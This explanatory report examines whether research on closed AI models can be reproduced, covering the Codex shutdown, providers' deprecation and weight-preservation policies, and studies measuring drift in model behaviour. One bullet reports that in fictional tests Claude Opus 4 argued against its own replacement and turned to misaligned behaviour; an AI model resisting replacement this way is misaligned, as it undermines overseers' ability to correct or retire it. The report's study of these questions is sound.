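# Changing and retired AI models: can research done on closed APIs be reproduced?

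## The Codex shutdown and the case against research on closed models

Many studies of artificial intelligence are experiments on language models, programs that answer or continue a text. Some of the most widely used are closed models, which run only on their providers' servers. Researchers send prompts to a closed model and receive its answers through an interface called an API. The provider keeps the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download, store and run themselves. The provider of a closed model can alter or withdraw it, and nobody outside the company can then repeat a study that used it. The argument over research on closed models took shape in March 2023, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced on a Monday that it would shut down Codex, its code-writing model, that Thursday.

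### Three days' notice

Codex was an offshoot of the language model GPT-3. OpenAI had trained it mainly on public code from GitHub and had offered it as a free, limited beta since 2021, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running list of the models the company has withdrawn, dates the announcement of the shutdown to 20 March 2023 and the shutdown itself to 23 March. The announcement covered four versions of Codex, including code-davinci-002, the one that recurs in the complaints. Such an announcement is called a deprecation. The model's retirement, which OpenAI prefers to call a shutdown, is the point after which requests to it fail.

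OpenAI told customers about the shutdown by email, and users pasted the text into *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The company explained that its newer GPT-3.5 models had advanced at coding tasks. It told everyone to move to GPT-3.5 Turbo and acknowledged that the move might be "temporarily inconvenient".

Some users could not easily switch from Codex to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Codex accepted prompts of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) and GPT-3.5 Turbo about half as many, so one forum user with prompts of over 5,000 tokens could not reuse them unchanged. GPT-3.5 Turbo also required a chat format, whereas Codex continued plain text. Researchers also used Codex for work other than programming. The Twitter user jkronand (2023) had been writing a tutorial on recent prompting methods and their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The papers it drew on had used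 the Codex model code-davinci-002, and comparing prompting methods is much easier if the model stays the same.

The announcement also threatened an experiment already under way. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) reports a laboratory study in which 120 students who had each taken one programming course wrote English descriptions of small programs for Codex to turn into code. Sessions with human participants take months to schedule and run, and the researchers write that losing the model halfway would have seriously compromised the results. They finished only because OpenAI postponed the shutdown. They now advise colleagues against using proprietary models, though they acknowledge that open models may perform worse and need expensive hardware.

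### Why a newer model will not do

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the general objection that same week in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Science depends on other people being able to verify a finding independently. Small changes in a model can greatly change the results researchers get from it, so verifying a result requires the exact model that produced it. A researcher who has only a newer model and gets a different result cannot tell whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong.

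The argument concerns reruns, which repeat a study with the same model, prompts and settings. A replication instead tests the study's claim with another model or new data. Codex's retirement made reruns impossible, but researchers could still attempt replications. A successful replication on a newer model supports the original claim, arguably better than a rerun would, because it shows that the effect is not specific to one model. A failed replication is harder to interpret, because only a rerun could show whether the original result was wrong or was specific to Codex.

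A rerun need not return the same text word for word. Codex gave its best code when it drew its answers partly at random. In the student experiment, participants resubmitted an unchanged prompt 107 times, and 86 of those resubmissions produced a genuinely different function. A rerun can still check whether rates and averages hold up, but it needs the same model, because a change of model might shift the average.

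It is uncertain how much research the shutdown put at stake. Kapoor and Narayanan open their post by saying that "hundreds" of papers would no longer be reproducible, but their search supports the figure they use elsewhere in the post, "about a hundred". They found 96 papers by searching the computer-science section of arXiv, the main online archive for papers in the field, for abstracts written after August 2021 that contain the word Codex. They call this a likely undercount because it leaves out other venues and unfinished drafts. The search would also miss any paper that used code-davinci-002 without naming Codex in its abstract, but it may include papers that mention Codex without having run it.

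Moving to OpenAI's newer models would not have solved the problem either, because the company updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 regularly. It also offered snapshots, which are dated versions that it promises not to change, but at the time it maintained them for only three months. Kapoor and Narayanan judged the prospects for reproducible work on these models "dim-to-nonexistent". That forecast was too pessimistic, since the GPT-4 snapshot of March 2023 remained in service until 26 March 2026, according to OpenAI's list. But researchers in 2023 could not have known this and had to plan on three months.

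Language models had become research infrastructure that other people build on, and Kapoor and Narayanan's broader complaint was that OpenAI was not maintaining it responsibly. Software companies usually give months or years of warning before they drop a product (OpenAI now promises at least six months for most models). As a remedy, they proposed open models such as BLOOM, which an international group of researchers had released the year before. Whether a developer should release a model's weights is a complex question that involves much more than reproducibility, and they claimed only that open models could be a key step.

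### OpenAI's reply, and how long the reprieve lasted

OpenAI spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick, quoted by The Decoder, responded that Codex had been a free beta with heavy limits on use from the start, and was not to be confused with "our actual widely available models". Researchers had indeed built on a product labelled as a beta, and the charge of neglected infrastructure is weaker for a beta than for a paid service. But this doesn't affect Kapoor and Narayanan's main argument that once a model is gone, a paper that relies on it is just as hard to check whether or not the model was a beta.

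In OpenAI's second answer, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had not realised how much people liked the model and that "we will continue to support it for researchers". Researchers would have to apply for access through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program. Kapoor and Narayanan were not satisfied, because OpenAI decided who got in by a process they called opaque. It was unclear who counted as a researcher, how long applicants would wait or how many OpenAI would approve. Above all, the programme offered Codex only "for a limited period of time", and nobody outside OpenAI knew how long that was.

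OpenAI's list contains code-davinci-002 twice, first with a shutdown date in March 2023 and again, under a notice of 6 July 2023, with a shutdown on 4 January 2024, a little over nine months later. The model was certainly running between those dates, because OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure on the afternoon of 2 June and the model's recovery. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. According to its *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, customers who had set the model up before 6 July 2023 could use it until 14 June 2024, almost fifteen months after the date in OpenAI's original announcement.

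So the exact model needed for a rerun was still answering requests more than a year after its supposed end, but most outsiders lacked permission to use it or an Azure deployment of the right age. The reprieve rescued the student experiment but did less for the published literature. In November 2023, some weeks before the model finally shut down, *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) reported that its discontinuation had made earlier papers difficult to reproduce, including one by the same software researchers. The researchers then tested open models on the same kind of task, hoping that their field would adopt them.

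The Researcher Access Program still exists, but it no longer provides access to retired models. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes grants of up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for twelve months, that researchers can spend on any of the company's publicly available models.

### Three problems, of which withdrawal is one part

Codex was an extreme case, and longer notice before shutdown could answer criticism based on it alone. Critics have since expanded their case. The fullest recent statement of it is *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026), by ten researchers at several American universities and the research group EleutherAI. They argue that closed models in their present form are unsuitable for most research that aims to learn something general about language models, and give three reasons.

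They call the first of these the versioning problem. A finding about a model is useful only if the model later offered under the same name behaves the same way, which is often uncertain. An undated name such as gpt-4o is an alias, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot, and there were three dated versions of GPT-4o when Michaelov and colleagues wrote. The result can be drift, a change over time in how a model offered under one name answers the same prompts. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported such drift for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. Even a stable version helps only while the provider offers it. Once it is withdrawn, the research on it "expires", as Michaelov and colleagues put it. The same weights can also give different answers on different hardware, or when stored at lower precision to save memory, and providers rarely disclose such details.

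The credit assignment problem would remain even if closed models never changed. A commercial service usually combines a language model with other parts. The provider may add hidden instructions ahead of the user's text, filter the output, or connect the model to a web search. It also sets the rule for picking each next word from the model's probabilities, often without disclosing that rule. Any of these choices can affect a score. For example, a language model with access to a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model alone, and an outsider who sees only the answers may attribute the improvement to the model itself. This particularly undermines comparisons between closed systems, because the system that scores higher may not have the better language model.

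Another problem is information restriction, which means that users of a closed model mostly get only text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and many tests require those probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten a pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model's text is consistent with the physical world, a researcher would compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves", which is unusual but possible, and "water", which is impossible. The model's single most likely answer reveals much less. Asking the model how confident it is does not help, because the figure it writes may not match the probability it computed. Some providers return a few probabilities, but the researchers know of no closed model since the original GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1 that lets users look up words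 they choose. Both have been retired, so outsiders now have less access to these probabilities than they had in 2020.

### What a closed model can still support

How much damage these problems do depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. Michaelov and colleagues sort research goals accordingly, and their verdicts, in slightly plainer words, are these:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
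|---|---|---|
| Existence proof: some system can do this | Yes | Yes |
| Producing a solution that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation: how a model behaves on given inputs | Only in principle, if someone fixes versioning | Yes |
| Comparison of two or more models | Only in principle, if someone fixes versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if someone fixes all three problems | Yes |
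| Explaining behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; it may also take the training data or code |

The top two rows hold because their conclusions do not depend on what later happens to the model. If a closed model finds a mathematical proof, anyone can check the proof after the model has gone. If a system once translated a text at a certain level, that level is achievable, and researchers may use it as an upper benchmark for open models. Readers of a published evaluation score, however, expect that someone who used the model again would get roughly the same result, and changes between versions undermine that expectation. Research on internal mechanisms requires the weights, so it cannot be done on a closed model.

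Michaelov and colleagues also make an exception for research on how people use AI systems and on the harm those systems do, since hundreds of millions of people use closed products and studying a different model would not answer the question. The student experiment with Codex was close to this kind of research. It shows that a closed model can be a legitimate choice for a study and still be withdrawn before the last participant has taken part.

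The obvious objection is that closed models may be the best available, so giving them up means studying weaker ones. The paper replies that calling a closed model better is itself a comparison, subject to the problems above, and that reported performance alone is generally no reason to prefer it. This seems to me too quick by the paper's own standard, which accepts an existence proof of a new ability as legitimate, and such a proof may be what makes a closed model worth studying.

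They concede that running a large open model takes hardware and expertise, but point to cheap hosting services and to publicly funded facilities in the United States and Europe. They also advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded an open model, and to keep a copy if they can, because developers can update or remove open models too.

For those who keep using closed models, the paper names three things a provider could do about versioning. It could let users specify the exact version they want, commit to keeping earlier versions available "for some reasonable period that enables most comparisons in practice", and give assurances that users can trust both. To the researchers' knowledge, no provider does all three.

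Snapshots partly meet the demand for exact versions. OpenAI's documentation page for one of its older models, *davinci-002*, describes them as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its behaviour stays consistent. The same page marks davinci-002 as deprecated, so researchers also need persistent access. It is harder to assure customers that a snapshot hasn't changed, because only OpenAI holds the weights. A customer who suspects a change can do little more than resend old prompts and compare the answers.

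## Why providers retire models, and what they now promise

Storing a retired model's weights costs little. Keeping the model available costs much more, because the provider has to hold those weights in the memory of specialised chips, ready for requests, and chips serving an old model are not free for a new one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives this as its main reason for retirement, writing in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of public access grow "roughly linearly with the number of models we serve". A tenth model therefore adds about as much cost and complexity as the ninth did, even if hardly anyone uses it.

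When OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) put that 0.1% at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. OpenAI said that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. It has given similar but briefer reasons for retiring models from its API. In September 2025 it cited "declining usage" of a batch of older models. For a larger batch in April 2026, it said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model.

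Both companies also describe the newer models as safer and more capable. Critics had called one version of GPT-4o sycophantic, for example, and Fortune reports that OpenAI gave the later GPT-5.2 more guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the attachments some people had formed to GPT-4o. Some of the people who wanted GPT-4o back objected to those guardrails.

The companies disclose very little about the costs. Anthropic says the cost grows "roughly linearly" but gives no amount in money or chips. OpenAI's 0.1% figure refers to people using ChatGPT, but most of the research at issue uses the API, which OpenAI left unchanged in January. OpenAI gave no figure for GPT-4o's share of API requests. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what it would cost to give researchers alone another year of access.

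### OpenAI's notice periods

OpenAI puts a date in the name of most snapshots, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The alias chat-latest instead points to whatever model ChatGPT is using. OpenAI released the alias in May 2026 and updated it in June, August and October, according to its *Changelog*. OpenAI recommends other models for software that customers depend on.

For the end of a model's life, OpenAI now promises three minimum periods of notice:

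- at least six months for generally available models;
- at least three months for specialised variants, such as those tuned for chat or coding, and for image generation models;
- possibly as little as two weeks for models with "preview" in their name.

All of these notice periods can be shortened if safety or compliance concerns require it. OpenAI emails customers who are using the model and lists the shutdown date on its deprecations page.

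OpenAI does not date the policy, but the six-month minimum was on that page by August 2026. Its practice had been close to this for some time. It gave Codex users three days' notice in March 2023, but that July it announced the retirement of its remaining GPT-3 models six months ahead, and in 2024 it gave users of gpt-4-32k a year. The policy has changed since August 2026, when the three-month class did not yet include image models. OpenAI gave users of gpt-image-1.5 six months' notice in June, but in November, after the wording had changed, it gave users of the later gpt-image-2 three months.

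OpenAI gave less than its six-month minimum notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut both down in the API on 14 January 2027, together with their smaller "mini" versions. These models are not previews and do not resemble OpenAI's examples of specialised variants, and OpenAI has not publicly invoked the exception for safety or compliance. Within a week, Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out that three months was half the promised minimum and that OpenAI's entry gave no reason. OpenAI's October changelog does not list the announcement. On 30 October a user started a thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum about a shutdown "without required notice". The thread still had no replies in mid-November. The January date still stood on 4 December, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

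The shutdown also ends models that customers have made themselves. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune its models, or train them further on the customer's own examples, but it keeps the resulting weights. It now shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same day as the model they came from. When OpenAI announced the retirement of a GPT-3.5 snapshot in 2023, it exempted the fine-tuned versions, which stayed available for two years after the original shut down. It then scheduled them for shutdown in October 2026. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user protested that many people had spent "disproportionate amounts of time" on such models.

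Customers also cannot simply fine-tune a newer model instead. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and planned to stop accepting new jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. Digital Matters reports that OpenAI has since changed that date to 15 December 2026. A research group that built an experiment on a fine-tuned GPT-4o will lose that model in January and have no self-serve way to make a similar one at OpenAI.

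A model may still be running after its shutdown, which OpenAI defines as the point after which it no longer accepts requests "through the standard API". In some cases, a developer may be able to keep using the model by buying dedicated capacity, meaning computing power reserved for that customer. OpenAI does not list a price or say which models qualify, and refers developers to its sales team.

OpenAI must keep a model's weights for as long as it sells access to that model. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it. But in its deprecation policy, OpenAI does not promise to keep the weights of retired models for any period.

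### Anthropic's shorter notice and stored weights

Every full Anthropic model name refers to a fixed snapshot of a model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that these names included a date until the Claude 4.6 generation, and that the same models also had undated aliases. Newer names such as claude-opus-4-6 have no date but still refer to one fixed model. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind such a name, and it releases any update under a new one. The promise does not cover the surrounding software, including safety classifiers and the code that picks words from the model's probabilities, and changes to that software occasionally cause minor differences in a model's behaviour.

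Anthropic promises less notice than OpenAI. Its *Model deprecations* commits to at least 60 days for publicly released models. Anthropic gave users of Claude 2 six months in early 2025, but its recent notices have stayed close to the minimum. On 23 November 2026, it told users of Claude Opus 4.5 that the model would retire on 22 January 2027, 60 days later.

Anthropic partly makes up for this by publishing an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, will retire "not sooner than" 9 November 2027. A researcher can therefore see at the start of a study how long the model should last, whereas under OpenAI's minimums they learn this only when a notice arrives. Anthropic labels these dates tentative, and models can remain active after them. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date in October 2026 and was still active in December.

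In November 2025 Anthropic added a promise about what happens afterwards. It will preserve the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and will do the same from now on for models in significant internal use. It called this a "small and low-cost first step" that would let it make past models available again. It gave four reasons why retirement has costs:

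- **Safety.** In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and when the scenario left it no ethical way to do so, it resorted to what Anthropic calls concerning misaligned behaviour.
- **Users.** Some people value a particular model's character even when a newer one is more capable.
- **Research.** There is still much to learn from past models, especially by comparing them with current ones.
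- **Model welfare.** Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic presents as the most speculative of the four.

Research is one of several motives for the commitment, and other parts of it address the rest. For example, before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use and stores the transcript with the weights.

Anthropic has promised to store its retired models, but not to provide access to them. It acknowledges on its deprecations page that researchers lose models they need for "ongoing and comparative studies". It hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but has not set a date.

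### The exception for Claude Opus 3

So far Anthropic has announced continued access for one retired model, Claude Opus 3, which it released in March 2024 and retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that all paying claude.ai users could keep using the model and that others could apply for API access, which it intended to grant "liberally". A researcher with approval can therefore still rerun a study that used Claude Opus 3.

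Anthropic chose this model because many users were fond of it and because researchers inside and outside the company found it interesting to study. The model's answers in its retirement interview included a request for somewhere to share its reflections, and Anthropic then gave it a blog. The company called these steps experimental and declined to commit to doing the same for every later model.

The offer was still available in October 2026. Anthropic has retired seven more models since January, from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has announced no similar arrangement for any of them. The absence of such arrangements from its list of retirements is only weak evidence that none exist, because the list also omits the continued access to Claude Opus 3.

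### Google's terms, and the three providers compared

Google Cloud announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out. It blocks new access one month before that date and permanently deactivates the model after it. These terms set no minimum notice period. According to the changelog copied by Tech Dev Notes (2026), users of Google's separate Gemini API had about two months' notice, from 15 June to 17 August 2026, before the shutdown of its Imagen 4 image models.

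Google also offers aliases that automatically move to the newest stable version. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reports that Google announced further retirements and "automatic routing" for some models on 1 December 2026, and that existing software may continue to work. If that means another model will answer requests sent to an old name, a researcher's program could keep running after the original model is retired.

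The lifespans in the table below run from release to retirement, whether past or scheduled. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the date in a snapshot's name stands in for its release date.

| Provider | Promised notice | Typical life of a snapshot | Promise to keep weights | Access after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | 16 to 29 months for the main models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 | None in its deprecation policy | Paid dedicated capacity, in some cases |
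| Anthropic | 60 days, plus an earliest retirement date | 12 to 15 months for models released in 2025 | Yes, for at least the company's lifetime | Claude Opus 3 only |
| Google | No minimum in its cloud terms | 12 to 16 months for Gemini text models | None in its cloud terms | None in its cloud terms |

OpenAI's snapshots have lasted longest, but newer ones are being retired sooner. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 ran for 40 months. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o will have run for 29 months when it shuts down, GPT-4.1 for 21 and GPT-5 for 16. Anthropic's newer models are also being retired sooner. Claude Opus 3 was in regular service for 22 months and Claude Opus 4.1 for 12.

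These dates apply to services the providers run themselves, and the same model can last longer or disappear sooner elsewhere. Microsoft sets its own schedule for the OpenAI models it sells through Azure, with a retirement date 18 months after launch and access limited to existing customers after 12 months. Amazon decides when Claude models retire on its Bedrock service. A researcher whose model has been removed from the provider's API may still find it on another company's cloud, as some Azure customers did with Codex until June 2024.

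## How much a model changes under the same name

A model can change long before its provider retires it. The provider may point an alias to a newer snapshot, or a single snapshot's answers may change while its name stays the same. The best-known study of drift measured changes from one snapshot to the next. More recent studies examined whether a fixed snapshot changes.

### Two snapshots, three months apart

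Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March 2023 and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to 0.1, close to its minimum of zero. They scored each of eight tasks on its own main measure, such as accuracy. For every task they also recorded the length of the answers and the mismatch, the share of questions on which a model's two snapshots gave different final answers.

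| Task and main measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | Change in GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | up 26.6 points |
| Counting happy numbers: correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | up 17.6 points |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | up 6 points |
| Opinion survey: answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | up 2 points |
| Writing code: runs and passes tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% | down 20 points |
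| HotpotQA agent: exact match with the right answer | 1.2% | 37.8% | down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam: correct | 86.6% | 82.4% | down 0.8 points |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both improved by about two points on the eighth task, a set of visual puzzles. On other tasks, one model often improved while the other got worse, so the results do not show a general decline.

The happy-number task shows how large a change could be. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The researchers asked how many happy numbers lay in a short interval and told the model to reason step by step. In March, GPT-4 followed that instruction, and its answers averaged about 2,160 characters. In June, its answers averaged 10 characters, and it usually replied that there was only one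 happy number.

A model's average score can change little even when many of its answers change. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical exam fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June snapshot corrected some old mistakes while making new ones. GPT-3.5 lost less than one point, though 27.9% of its answers changed. Rerunning a study of average scores might have shown little difference, but a study of which questions the model gets wrong would have had quite different results.

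Some of that mismatch is chance. On the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each snapshot twice, 2.8% of the March answers and 7.0% of the June answers differed between runs, so the drift on the survey was well beyond the models' ordinary randomness. They report no repeat runs for the medical exam, so it is unclear how much of the 12.2% is drift.

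### The dispute over prime numbers

The study became famous for its result on prime numbers. In the first version, from July 2023, Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. But all 500 numbers they tested were prime. As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), such a test gives full marks to a model that always answers "prime" and none to one that always answers "composite".

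Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the models on 500 composite numbers. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so a model could not identify it as composite by a shortcut such as looking at the last digit. The March snapshot of GPT-4 called nearly all the numbers prime, and the June snapshot called nearly all of them composite. They concluded that the models were mostly guessing and GPT-4's usual guess had flipped.

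Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, which they drew at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The old and new figures fit together:

| GPT-4 snapshot | Primes correct | Composites correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 488 of 500 (97.6%) | 352 of 500 (70.4%) | 840 of 1,000 (84.0%) |
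| June 2023 | 12 of 500 (2.4%) | 499 of 500 (99.8%) | 511 of 1,000 (51.1%) |

The March figure for composites, 352, is the 840 correct answers minus the 488 correct primes. For June, the revised paper reports that 49.9% of all answers were correct composites and 48.8% were primes mistaken for composites. It misprints the sum as 99.7% instead of 98.7%, but the two shares agree with the table.

The March snapshot thus recognised 70% of Chen and colleagues' composites and hardly any of Narayanan and Kapoor's. The choice of numbers probably explains the difference. About 67% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, and Chen and colleagues report that the March snapshot correctly identified composites divisible by 2 or 5. A program that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4. One of the paper's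 own examples fits this pattern. The number 4,323 is 3 × 1,441, but the March snapshot wrote that the division left a remainder and called it prime.

Chen and colleagues can fairly reply that the March snapshot's reasoning steps did help. Telling it to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The same instruction made almost no difference to the June snapshot, which did not follow it and usually answered with only yes or no. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change, but objected that the March snapshot typically listed the possible factors and then stated that none of them divided the number, without doing the divisions. The two sides can both be right, because the March snapshot gave more correct answers on ordinary numbers but still could not reliably test whether a number was prime.

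### Why changed behaviour is enough to spoil a rerun

Narayanan and Kapoor's broader argument rests on a distinction between capability, which is what a model can do given a suitable prompt, and behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months for the largest models and is too expensive to repeat. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, costs much less and can bring out or suppress what the model has learned. Companies fine-tune regularly, so one should expect behaviour to shift while capabilities stay largely the same. Everything in the study was consistent with that, they wrote, and none of it showed a loss of capability. (It doesn't rule one out either.)

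The coding task supports them. The June snapshot of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the text that was not code, 52% of the March programs and 70% of the June programs passed the tests. This is a rise from 26 to 35 of only 50 problems, but the headline result was a fall to 10%.

A change in format can also make a model look better. The HotpotQA agent is a program that uses a language model to search Wikipedia and answer questions that draw on several sources. It can read the model's replies only if they follow a set format. In one example, the March snapshot of GPT-4 found the right answer but put it in the wrong format, so the agent returned an error. Much of GPT-4's jump from 1.2% to 37.8% may therefore come from following the format more often.

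None of this helps a researcher who wants to rerun a study, because a rerun uses the original prompts. If 52% of the programs ran in the original study and only 10% run in the rerun, the researcher could clean up the output or try new prompts until the score recovered. But that would be a different procedure, and someone would have to decide how much adjustment was fair. Other studies examine the model's behaviour itself. In a survey of its opinions, GPT-4 would have answered nearly every question in March and fewer than a quarter in June.

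Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this point and added that drift makes it hard to build reliable products on these APIs. Their critique undermines the popular claim that GPT-4 had got worse, but not the argument about reproducibility.

### When an alias moves

Chen and colleagues compared the March and June snapshots, which OpenAI offered as different versions. Their results show how much the model behind an alias can change when the provider points the alias to the next snapshot. They do not show that either snapshot changed while it was in service. Researchers who named the March snapshot in their requests would have avoided this drift for as long as OpenAI kept that snapshot available.

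The model behind an alias can change often. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counted ten documented releases in nineteen months behind one alias, deepseek-chat, in the Chinese company DeepSeek's API. Only two of the nine providers it examined publish a central list of the snapshot each alias currently points to. Behaviour behind an alias has also changed since 2023. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through one alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

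The longest series of measurements comes from materials science. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) repeatedly asked GPT models over 18 months to predict bandgaps, a property that helps determine how well a material conducts electricity, using the same prompts and test materials each time. The largest deviation from each model's average error was 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

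Venugopal and colleagues trace the 43% to a change in OpenAI's endpoint (the address that receives requests for a model) on 20 November 2024. That looks more like a moved alias than an altered snapshot, but it is hard to be sure because the paper identifies its models only by general names such as GPT-4o. The smaller figures are even harder to interpret. The researchers say these may reflect changes at OpenAI or the models' own randomness, and a series like this cannot separate the two without a measure of how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

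### Why identical requests get different answers

Much of the randomness is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the API turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. At temperature T, the probability of token i with score z_i is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens whose scores differ by 0.1. At a temperature of 1 it picks the higher-scoring one about 52% of the time, at 0.1 about 73% of the time, and at 0.01 almost always. Chen and colleagues' study used a temperature of 0.1, which reduces the randomness but doesn't remove it.

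Even at a temperature of zero, identical requests can get different answers. As Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the rest of the batch can slightly alter the token scores for any one request. Successive requests may also go to different chips. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice.

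A researcher needs to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary before attributing a difference to drift. Kaplan recommends comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, which should differ only by noise. He describes Chen and colleagues' figures of 2.8% and 7.0% as the closest counterpart to this test in earlier published work on deployed models.

### Testing a fixed snapshot from outside

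The best evidence on fixed snapshots comes from Chauvin and colleagues, who avoided the randomness of word choice by recording the token probabilities that some APIs return. Every hour for more than four months in 2025, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints run by ten providers and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They then compared the averages over successive 24-hour periods. To avoid false alarms, they flagged only jumps at least twelve standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation.

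They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, but none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which they had watched for a combined 6.9 years. One of those 19, the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, showed no change between June and December. This is good evidence that OpenAI kept its models broadly stable over that period, though it doesn't exclude smaller changes. The ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google.

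Only three of the 37 changes affected closed models, including one to gpt-4o on Microsoft's Azure and one to grok-4 at xAI. Neither name includes a date, so the provider may have pointed the same name to a different version. The method also cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

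The other 34 changes were on open-weight models that companies host for their customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the output of 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models with the output of the weights Meta had released, and found that 11 did not match. A researcher who relies on a hosting service may have to run the same check. Nobody outside the provider can run it on a closed model, because it requires the original weights.

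A newer method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), detects changes without access to weights or probabilities. It looks for prompts on which a model at temperature zero alternates between two first tokens. The two tokens are practically tied, so even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, and one of them stops appearing. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. The public changelog of one hosting company, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

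Such tests can reveal a change, but they cannot prove that a model is the one a provider says it is. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers they examined lets outsiders verify that the model answering a request is the one described in its published evaluations. The model name returned with an answer is only the provider's claim. By contrast, the hosting service Replicate labels each deployed version with a code computed from its contents, so anyone who records the code can later check that the version is identical.

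### Faults and changes the providers have disclosed

Anthropic itself reported the clearest case of a fixed snapshot giving different answers. In August and early September 2025, three faults in its serving systems made Claude's answers worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses more often than it should have. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says that running Claude on three different hardware platforms was one of the difficulties.

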